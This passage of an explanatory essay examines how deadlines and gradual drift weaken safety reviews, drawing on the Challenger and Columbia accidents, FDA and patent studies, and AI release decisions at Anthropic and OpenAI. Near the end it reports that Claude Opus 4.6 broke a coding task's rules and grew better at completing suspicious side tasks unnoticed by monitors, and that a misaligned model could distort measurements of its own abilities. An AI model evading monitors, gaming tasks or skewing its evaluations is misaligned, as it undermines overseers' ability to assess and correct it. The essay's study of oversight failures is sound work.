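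Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the analysis. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and four managers there reversed the recommendation against launching. When the managers at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Vaughan found that during the break, the most senior decision-maker at Marshall had been listing the people to phone to cancel the launch. The engineers in Utah still objected, but the managers at Marshall did not know that, and the engineers did not know about the list.

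According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had made its contractor prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have demanded proof that it was safe. Vaughan attributes this to NASA's insistence on numerical evidence for every engineering recommendation. The rule made sense for a recommendation to launch, but when managers applied it to a recommendation to wait, the lack of data about cold O-rings counted in favour of launching. The Herald's standing orders had a similar effect because they treated silence as readiness to sail. A firm's review process would work the same way if an AI system launched by default whenever the reviewer ran out of time to find a problem.

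By Vaughan's account, NASA managers followed every launch decision rule before the Challenger disaster, which makes it a poor example of people skipping checks under deadlines. Engineers and managers had instead come to accept more damage to the booster joints. Vaughan also rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule, since they could have waited until that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40°F to 50°F. She thinks schedule pressure mattered, but that it affected everyone over several years and had already made it impossible to stop flying and test why the joints behaved as they did.

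A reader can accept all of this and still blame the managers. The engineers who knew the joint best advised them against flying in conditions nobody had tried. Normalisation may explain why the advice did not alarm them more, but they had the authority to delay the launch by a few hours.

### Columbia: the same organisation, 17 years later

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It also created a safety office at its headquarters, but the safety staff at each space flight centre still reported to that centre's director. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, again killing seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and hit the wing.

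NASA's original design rules prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris. The tank shed debris on the first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near the point where the tank joins the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had noticed four foam losses from this ramp before Columbia's last flight.

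| Launch | Foam lost | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly, then closed it after repairing the tiles |
| January 1990 | Part of a hole 28 inches across | Declared an anomaly, then closed it, suggesting that there were gaps under the foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an accepted risk; another said the foam loss was not a safety issue |
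| October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Declined to declare an anomaly and asked for a study |

If NASA declared an anomaly, it had to solve the problem before the next launch or show that it was harmless. In 2002, managers instead asked for a study due on 5 December, although the next shuttle was to launch on 10 November. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. This fits the popular idea of drift better than Challenger does, because managers took a problem out of the procedure that would have delayed the next flight.

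Space shuttle managers were under pressure to keep flying. The programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and they had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this deadline encouraged them to continue flying after the foam loss in October 2002. By then, in the board's view, the schedule pressure and the "silent safety program" of the Challenger years "had returned to NASA".

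In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) quotes Admiral Gehman, who chaired the accident investigation board, as saying that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while workers unanimously reported a lot of it. The managers apparently did not feel the pressure, and if that is typical, asking executives whether deadlines affect safety will not reveal much.

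Four harmless foam losses were also weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. If one loss in five destroyed the shuttle, the chance of four losses without an accident would still be 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The managers had learned only that an accident was far from certain, and they seem to have treated this as reassurance.

The Columbia accident should not count as independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory because, according to Columbia Magazine, she was asked to join the investigation. But the dates and classifications come from NASA's own records, so the most important evidence doesn't depend on her interpretation.

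### Why nobody follows procedures to the letter

Rasmussen thought it was hopeless to try to prevent drift by enforcing rules, because "practically speaking" people never follow instructions to the letter. The writer of a procedure usually imagines a single task, but the person doing it has several under way and faces conditions the writer could not foresee. Even nuclear plant operators, whose work is unusually regulated, repeatedly modify their instructions. Civil servants can protest by following every rule exactly, which works as a strike.

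Investigators can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but they would probably have found one on an ordinary day too.

Many departures from procedure are reasonable responses to a badly designed job. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes hospital staff who skip the barcode scan when the scanner malfunctions, because the patient needs the medication on time, and clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. The staff with the faulty scanner have a better reason, but both shortcuts save time and the patient is usually fine.

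Some departures from procedure make people safer. Rasmussen reports that researchers who sailed with US aircraft carriers saw crews drop the formal hierarchy when flight operations sped up, and work in a looser arrangement in which people made up for each other's errors. At NASA, following the usual rules did harm on the night before the Challenger launch. Some people with potentially useful information kept quiet during that night's call because of their position and the rules about who could speak. Vaughan suggests that a less adversarial meeting might have ended differently. She thinks perhaps the hardest lesson of the case is that an organisation needs people who follow safety rules automatically under pressure and also recognise when the rules do not fit.

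There is no simple way to tell skilled adaptation from drift. Departing from a rule is probably safer if the person knows what the rule protects against and has another way to provide that protection. It also helps if they tell someone who does not share the deadline. The reviewer who skips the permissions test might well meet the first condition, since the change was trivial, but nobody else at the firm would find out that the test had become optional.

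Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, showed that reasonable adaptations can be dangerous even without a deadline. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The written rules barred all aircraft from the area until fighters had checked it, but Army helicopters routinely went in earlier. The fighter pilots still expected to be first. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work, which does no harm while the units work apart. It becomes dangerous when they have to rely on each other and each assumes that the other still follows the original rules.

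### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "the ferry must not sail with its doors open". Investigators can then ask who was supposed to enforce the constraint, whether they had the power to, and how they would have known of a violation. The Herald's captain had the power to stay in port but no way of knowing the doors were open. People can also work in different ways within a constraint, which avoids much of the difficulty with detailed procedures.

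Leveson's approach shifts attention from whether people followed the steps to whether anyone could tell that a limit was near. Rasmussen similarly wrote that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. In the example firm, nobody measures how many tests the reviewers skip. Leveson's approach does not by itself favour built-in controls, because a person, a machine or a regulator can enforce a constraint.

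### How strong is the evidence?

Almost all of these cases became famous because they ended in disaster. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations migrate towards accidents. Such cases cannot show how much drift raises the risk of an accident. Suppose 90% of chemical plants drift, and drifting plants have accidents no more often than the others. Investigators would still find drift in 90% of the plants that had accidents, and it would look like the cause. To rule this out, investigators would also have to examine plants that drifted without an accident and plants that did not drift.

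NASA's records partly show what happens when drift does not end in an accident. Sedlar and colleagues note that O-rings came back eroded from 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, all of which landed safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs, but it caused a disaster only on Columbia's last flight. These hazards usually did no harm, which is why people got used to them. Two lost shuttles in 113 flights is still a terrible record, but a firm whose failures do less harm might reasonably accept that sort of risk for some of its systems.

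The space programme also offers an example of schedule pressure without a disaster. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency in early 2006 as again under dangerous pressure to fly, with a redesigned fuel tank at the launch site before its tests were complete. The shuttle Discovery flew that July and returned safely. Hardly anyone uses that flight to teach drift, though they might have if it had gone badly.

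Hindsight makes the problem worse. Anyone who knows how Challenger ended will see the cold launch of January 1985 as an obvious warning and pay less attention to the damage at 75°F. Vaughan tried to correct for this by reconstructing events in order, using what people knew at each point. The objection applies less to Columbia's foam, because NASA recorded its decision to treat the October foam loss differently before anyone knew what would follow. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a 2013 analysis, which found that NASA's anomaly reports declined in the run-up to both disasters. It proposed that staff had stopped regarding familiar problems as anomalies. NASA may also have fixed some of these problems, although it had not fixed the foam.

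Another reason Rasmussen's model is difficult to test is that he put no scale on it. He does not say how quickly practice moves towards the boundary or how an organisation could tell how much margin it has left. Either outcome therefore fits the model, since a firm that has an accident can be said to have crossed the boundary and a firm that doesn't may not have reached it yet. He acknowledged that finding the boundaries was still a research problem outside tightly structured systems such as power plants.

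Researchers in many industries have nonetheless found the idea useful. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases and reviewed 33 works on normalisation of deviance in high-risk industries, including hospitals, oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting. Recurring themes included production pressure, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. The gradual loss of a sense of danger appeared in only three of them, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. The reviewers suggest that a medical culture of individual blame may keep the subject hidden. It may also matter that the danger in a hospital is mostly to patients rather than staff.

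These counts measure what authors chose to discuss, so they are not rates of deviance. The search terms selected papers that already used the concept, and most of these were conceptual articles or relied on existing reports and case studies. One person did all the coding, and the model the reviewers built from the results is untested. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call for experiments and direct observation.

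There is less evidence on deadlines than on drift. In these studies, production pressure includes tight budgets, short staffing, ambitious targets and fixed dates, which usually occur together. The hurried charts at Thiokol are a rare case in which a single deadline visibly made a safety check worse, and even there nobody can say whether better charts would have stopped the launch. To isolate the effect of deadlines, researchers need to count the checks people carry out on both busy and quiet days, whether or not anything goes wrong, as some statistical studies have done.

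## What do measurements show about deadlines, workload and the quality of checks?

People tend to use "deadline pressure" for several different things that can make a busy reviewer's work worse. A reviewer in the example firm may have one hour for a case that used to get five hours. They may be tired because it is their sixth case of the day. They may have enough time for this case but know that 40 teams are waiting. Or they may lose a bonus if they answer after Friday.

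Less time per case, fatigue, queue pressure and penalties for lateness need different remedies. For example, a day off will not help a reviewer whose manager allows only an hour per case. Researchers have measured these effects among drug regulators, patent examiners, hospital staff and food inspectors, though some studies separate the effects better than others. There seem to be no comparable measurements for people who review AI systems.

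### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest, though Congress later shortened the 12 months to ten. If the FDA fell short of the nine-in-ten target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

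Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first asked whether deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. For 1,034 drugs, they calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and about 12 times as likely as in month eight. Drugs from before the deadlines show no such peak. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, approvals in the tenth month jumped, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

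Researchers took 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

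The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 4% of drugs normally get a new warning, the odds are 4 to 96, or about 0.042. An odds ratio of 3.27 raises the odds to about 0.136, which is a chance of 12%. So an odds ratio of 3.27 roughly triples the risk of a rare event, but it raises the risk of a common event by a smaller factor, for example from 40% to 69%.

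The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors. The range for withdrawals is wide, probably because withdrawals are rare, and runs from a modest increase to a very large one. The range for discontinuations includes 1, so the data are consistent with no difference.

The FDA did not choose approval dates at random, and difficult applications may take longer and carry more risk. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, the company's experience and the year. They also compared deadline approvals with approvals of similar drugs at other times. Neither method fully accounts for how worrying the reviewers found the trial results.

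The study also does not establish how a deadline would do harm. The proposed explanation is that hurried reviewers cut short the last steps, such as consulting outside advisers and settling the wording of the label, but Carpenter and colleagues write that they did not test it. FDA staff had complained about this kind of rushing in a 2003 survey by government inspectors. Drugs that the FDA approved near the deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but only in one of the study's two statistical models.

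### The dispute over the drug figures

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had published a similar finding in 2008, and FDA officials objected to it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites the response by Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple as evidence that the 2008 results may not be robust. Carpenter's 2012 paper acknowledges the debate but describes itself as a separate study with a different purpose. It covers a longer period, and deadline approvals were not significantly safer than others in any of its robustness checks.

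Nardinelli and Lanthier returned to the subject with Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They concluded that, apart from priority status and an existing boxed warning, the easily quantified information in an FDA review generally does not predict later safety problems. They suggested that such problems may be impossible to spot before a drug goes on sale. If so, a reviewer with more time would have approved the same drugs with the same labels. The FDA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion could still be right.

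A later analysis, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), supports Carpenter's main point but shows a smaller effect. It covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, with a range of 1.19 to 3.05. The two studies are not fully independent, because both cover approvals from 2001 to 2007.

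In the same analysis, drugs whose review took less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety problems as the others, most likely because clear-cut applications go through quickly. A firm that looked only at how long its reviews took might conclude that its fastest reviewers were its best, when they had been given the easiest cases.

### Rushing when nobody imposes a penalty

Cohen and colleagues also found that regulators hurry before dates that carry no official penalty. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% expected from an even spread. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

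Official targets would not produce this pattern, since the FDA, for example, reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a break. December approvals were especially numerous in years when the regulators had approved few drugs in earlier months.

Drugs from these busy periods had more reports of harmful effects, including deaths, than other drugs for the same diseases. The drugs were no more chemically novel than the others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December review. Reports of harm are a rough measure, since widely used drugs produce more of them and many cases go unreported. Cohen and colleagues also point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, hastier approvals might help patients on balance. They could not measure the benefits to patients, so they do not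 answer that question.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence on time per case comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, and spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The office allots hours according to the examiner's field and grade, and each promotion cuts the allotment by 10% to 15%. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14.

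In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners don't get easier ones. As an examiner's allotted time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The average grant rate across the office was 68%.

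The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and objected less often that an invention was obvious. Those objections take the most time, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. An examiner who finds no grounds for refusal must grant the patent, so less searching leads fairly directly to more grants.

However, examiners also gain experience and lose some supervision as they are promoted. The data suggest that experience does not make them more lenient, because grant rates jumped at promotion and then drifted down during an examiner's years at grade 14. Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of higher grant rates, since the last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own decisions. When the analysis controls for experience, grant rates rose by 10.8 percentage points across all promotions, and 5.8 of those points came with the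 last two. Yet in artificial intelligence, those two promotions took away only about four hours, while the earlier ones had taken away almost 18.

The 5.0 points from the earlier promotions are therefore a cleaner estimate of the effect of less time alone. This effect is still substantial, but about a quarter of the headline figure of 19. It is less certain whether the additional patents were mistakes, because Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly. They found that owners generally renewed the later patents less often and that other inventors cited them less, which suggests lower quality but doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

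### A deadline in the same office

Patent examiners also had to meet a quota every two weeks, so the effects of a deadline and a cut in hours can be compared within the same office, which is rarely possible. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that examiners completed nearly half of their first reports immediately before the deadline.

Examiners with fewer hours per case granted more patents, but examiners rushing to meet a quota rejected more applications in the first round. Rejecting when rushed makes sense because a grant is final, whereas an examiner who rejects an application too hastily can look at it properly when the applicant replies. The main harm was delay. According to Wasserman and Frakes, procrastination may have caused nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the patent office's backlog.

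In 2011 the office kept the quota but added bonuses for examiners with shorter average review times, measured in days, which gave them a reason to finish cases throughout the fortnight. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that the share of first reviews finished on the last day promptly fell by about half, and the excess of hasty rejections almost disappeared. Applicants got answers sooner. To check accuracy, they compared decisions with those of the European Patent Office, which spends considerably more on each application, and found no decline in accuracy.

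Some last-minute rejections may have been careful decisions, since examiners might have saved close calls for the end of the fortnight and rejected them to gain another round of review. The reform is still good evidence that a manager can remove a deadline rush by changing the incentives.

The patent studies suggest that people in a hurry choose the answer that the rules make easiest. If the example firm lets systems launch unless a reviewer objects, hurried reviewers will probably let more of them through. If reviewers can pause the deadline by asking the team for more information, they will probably ask a lot of unnecessary questions instead. The second arrangement is more annoying but safer, as long as teams don't start bypassing it.

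### Fatigue

In the largest study of fatigue, Dai, Milkman and colleagues tracked hand washing by 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, covering 13.7 million occasions on which they should have cleaned their hands. Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift study finds* reports that sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the staff's badges, so no observers were needed.

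Staff rule compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift, from about 43% in the first hour to about 35% in the last, according to *The impact of time at work and time off from work on rule compliance* (2015), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient safety site. The decline was steeper when the work was more intense, and staff who had a longer break between shifts complied more on the next one.

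This evidence concerns tiredness and workload rather than deadlines, because the caregivers had no deadline for washing their hands. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the problem, since staff skipped more than half of the occasions even in the first hour. The researchers' estimate that the decline could cause 600,000 additional infections a year in the United States is an extrapolation, as the sensors did not measure infections.

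Hand washing is a side task for nurses, and people might keep up their main task better. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, tested this with food safety inspectors, whose main task is finding violations. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, so they would record about 9% fewer in a fourth inspection than in a first. This was not simply because they left cleaner kitchens until later. They also recorded 5.07% fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past the usual end of the working day, which looks more like a deadline effect than tiredness.

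Inspectors also carried over their impressions from one kitchen to the next. Each additional violation at one establishment raised the number they recorded at the next, unrelated establishment by 1.51%. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would find 11% more violations if managers eliminated the time-of-day effects and doubled the carry-over effect. This gain is worthwhile because it requires no additional inspectors, but it is small compared with the 55% difference between the insurance company's underwriters on the same case.

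### Queue pressure

The effect of a long queue is the hardest to isolate, because people who see one tend to spend less time on each case and to work until they are tired. In the earlier research that Ibanez and Toffel summarise, workers generally speed up when more work arrives, but may slow down if the overload lasts. Some skip tasks, do them less thoroughly or leave their records incomplete.

Speeding up is not necessarily harmful, since people may have been working slowly before. Regulators hurried their December drug approvals most when they had approved little earlier in the year. This pattern fits queue pressure fairly well, but it fits a worry about disappointing annual totals equally well. Cohen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because the data do not record when regulators rejected drugs.

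### Which effects would a company reviewing AI systems face?

When a company's portfolio grows faster than its review team, the most likely problem is that reviewers have less time for each case. The example firm's three reviewers would have to cut their time per review by three-quarters to keep up with 120 systems. Patent examiners have about half as much time per application at grade 14 as at grade 7. Their job is fairly similar to the reviewers', because they read a technical proposal, look for problems and have to give reasons for refusing. With less time, the firm's reviewers would probably approve more, and miss mainly the problems that take longest to find.

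Those reviewers would also face queue pressure, since teams would always be waiting. Penalties for lateness depend more on how the company is run. An internal reviewer may face no formal penalty but may still feel pressure from a product team that has a launch date and works nearby. Drug companies want approval just as badly, but they don't employ the FDA's reviewers. None of these studies measured pressure from colleagues, which could matter a good deal in hurried AI evaluations.

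Fatigue probably has little effect on someone who does one five-hour review a day. It would have a much larger effect on an employee who spends the afternoon approving an AI agent's actions one at a time. That work is more like hand washing, because each check is brief and easy to skip, and skipping one usually has no visible consequence.

The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI systems. A restaurant violation has no obvious equivalent in an AI system, and a drug stays chemically the same after approval, whereas a vendor can replace an AI system's model a week later. Companies can also switch off a faulty AI system in an afternoon, while the harm from a drug may take years to appear.

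The studies also provide little evidence about the slow erosion in Rasmussen's model, because most of them compare hours, days or stages of a review. The patent data even point slightly the other way. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates fell the longer an examiner stayed at one grade. They suggest that examiners may learn to work within a shorter time allotment, in which case people who lose time do not necessarily keep getting worse.

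A company could measure how hurry affects its own reviews, but only if the effect is large. Suppose serious faults later turn up in 12% of the systems that the example firm reviewed in a hurry and 4% of the others. The firm would need about 180 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. It does 54 reviews a month across its 27 systems, so if half were hurried, reaching that number would take between six and seven months, plus the time for faults to appear. If the true rates were 6% and 4%, it would take nearly six years.

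## How far do AI companies depend on individual judgement made under time pressure?

AI companies have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They publish some of their reasoning, and former employees have described the pressure behind it. Researchers have also watched governance staff at work in two ordinary firms. In most of these cases, a lot depends on a few people's judgement. It is harder to show that deadlines made their judgement worse or that standards have slipped over time.

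### Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards for each Claude model to what the model can do. One of the policy's thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that AI that can do research by itself could speed up AI development so much that nobody can assess the risks in time.

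Anthropic had set cut-off scores on automated tests to show that a model falls short of this threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached these scores.

| Automated test | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small research projects (score) | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times at best, or 427 times with experimental tools |
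| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% | 65.8% |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |

High scores mean that the tests can no longer rule out that a model could replace a researcher, but they do not prove that it can, because the tests consist of fairly short, well-defined tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on employees' impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 technical staff.

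Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticised the report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision. This process is better than the one available to the example firm's reviewers, but it still depended on the judgement of the people involved because the scores could not settle the question.

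### How five yeses became none

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to contradict their view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gives the final result as none out of 16.

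Anthropic describes contacting only the people whose answers pointed towards stricter safeguards. Checking odd answers is sensible, but someone who answered "unlikely" might also have misread the question.

Checking only the yeses is probably less of a problem than it seems. Suppose three of the 16 really believed that the model could replace a researcher, and one person in five answered wrongly by mistake. On average, the survey would produce five yeses and 11 noes, which is the result Anthropic got. Of the five yeses, 2.6 would be mistakes and 2.4 would come from believers, so checking only the yeses would miss an average of 0.6 of the three believers.

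A more serious concern is that people may have softened their answers because colleagues had asked them to justify a view that might complicate the release, though nothing in Anthropic's account shows that they did. A company could make this less likely by having someone outside the release team contact everybody, which for 16 people would take an afternoon.

Even if none of the 16 people asked really thought the model could replace a researcher, that would be weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. If 17% of all staff thought it could, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would be too many, though it expected a model above the threshold to get "many".

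Besides the survey, Anthropic looked at how its engineers used Opus 4.6, and found a significant number of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Survey participants said that the model lacked taste and had trouble revising a plan when new information arrived. Anthropic still called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

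The safeguards for Opus 4.6 would have been much the same whichever way the two decision-makers had ruled on AI R&D-4. A model above that threshold needs a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic has reduced the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a case for every more capable frontier model so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments", and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. The example firm could do the same by applying the stricter rule to any system that its reviewers find hard to classify. However, Anthropic published the document only after the launch, so outsiders could not check it beforehand.

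### Biology, where the judgement mattered more

Anthropic describes no similar fallback for biological weapons. It decided that Opus 4.6 did not need the next level of safeguards, but wrote that this conclusion was less clear than it would like. The automated biology tests no longer helped much, so the company relied on experts who probed the model and on trials with human participants.

In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise used Opus 4.6 to plan a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, so a model now has to be more helpful before it causes alarm. Anthropic said the new threshold better reflects the problems people meet when carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. Participants who used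 Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model would have passed under either threshold.

The time limit may have made more difference than the threshold. Participants averaged 8.4 failures in two days with the older model Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may therefore look less helpful than Opus 4.5 partly because its users had to stop a day sooner, which someone trying to make a weapon would not have to do. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap.

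Anthropic seems alert to the danger of drift. It declined to treat another biology test as strong evidence of safety because comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that an important threshold has been crossed.

### Testing under time pressure

Anthropic mentions time pressure in describing its testing rather than its final decision. Employees used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic points out that a model with harmful goals could use such access to distort measurements of its abilities.

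Anthropic gives two reasons for judging that this was not a significant risk. It believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The first reason presumably relies on experience with earlier models, which is less reassuring if each new model is more capable. The second would be circular if all the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to repair, but outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, so finding no evidence of bad goals is slightly less reassuring than before.

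An honest mistake seems more likely than sabotage. Anthropic warns that teams on tight schedules may accept changes to code that they don't fully understand, and a bad fix could raise or lower a score. But hurried people make mistakes without AI too, and AI can find some of them. When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across models, the comparison revealed grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules of a coding task. Employees had found the same rule-breaking in the previous model by reading transcripts.

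This was how Anthropic worked in February 2026, and it may handle the stronger models it has released since then differently.

### OpenAI and the sprint between launches

When he resigned, David Robinson criticised OpenAI for rushing from one launch to the next. He was well placed to judge its safety work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company and helped draft its preparedness framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

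Iterative deployment lets ordinary users find problems that no tester thought of, but it only works if the first failure is small enough to recover from. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's view that failures are inevitable and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he is right about them, replacing them would not solve the problem.

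An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also reports that OpenAI delayed a model's release over safety concerns. This is evidence that OpenAI sometimes puts safety ahead of a launch date. However, a company can delay a launch whenever it finds a problem and still give its staff too little time to look for problems. Finding out whether this happened at OpenAI would require comparing how long it tested each of the 12 models whose safety reports Robinson oversaw, and what it left out, but Reuters does not give this information.

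Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent AI, made a similar complaint before Robinson. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Similar complaints from two senior people more than two years apart are some evidence of a problem. But people who resign over safety are likely to be among the least satisfied, and satisfied employees seldom speak publicly about their decision to stay.

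Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article in The Atlantic that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, before OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, it had discovered that he had not been forthcoming about several issues, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. If the account is accurate, this was an actual lapse in procedure, which is more specific evidence than a general complaint about culture. But it doesn't show that a deadline caused the breach or that breaches became more common.

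### A governance officer working alone

Small firms can depend on one person even more heavily than Anthropic depends on its two decision-makers. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. Before the study, the firm's AI governance existed mainly in his head and in documents that others rarely used. He translated the law into technical language by himself and tried to get colleagues' attention while they were launching products.

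In November 2025 he ran a workshop on the European Union's AI Act for eight members of the development team. It lasted 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders thought they could spare. Afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources.

The team sorted 14 legal requirements by effort and usefulness. They were keen on automatic logging because it would also help them trace errors customers reported, and they installed a logging system. They rated formal risk management and technical documentation as a lot of work for little benefit, because these seemed to serve auditors more than users. Developers at a busy firm will probably do the governance work that also helps them build the product, and put off the rest.

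The workshop made some participants more positive about governance, and one said it now seemed less like a "necessary evil", but it did not give the officer any more hours. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the new attitudes may not last, and that participants may answer a colleague differently from an outsider. They followed the results for only eight weeks, in one firm whose products did not count as high-risk under the Act. The firm had also volunteered to prepare for rules it might never have to follow, and many other firms are probably less enthusiastic.

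### Well-funded procedures that people ignore

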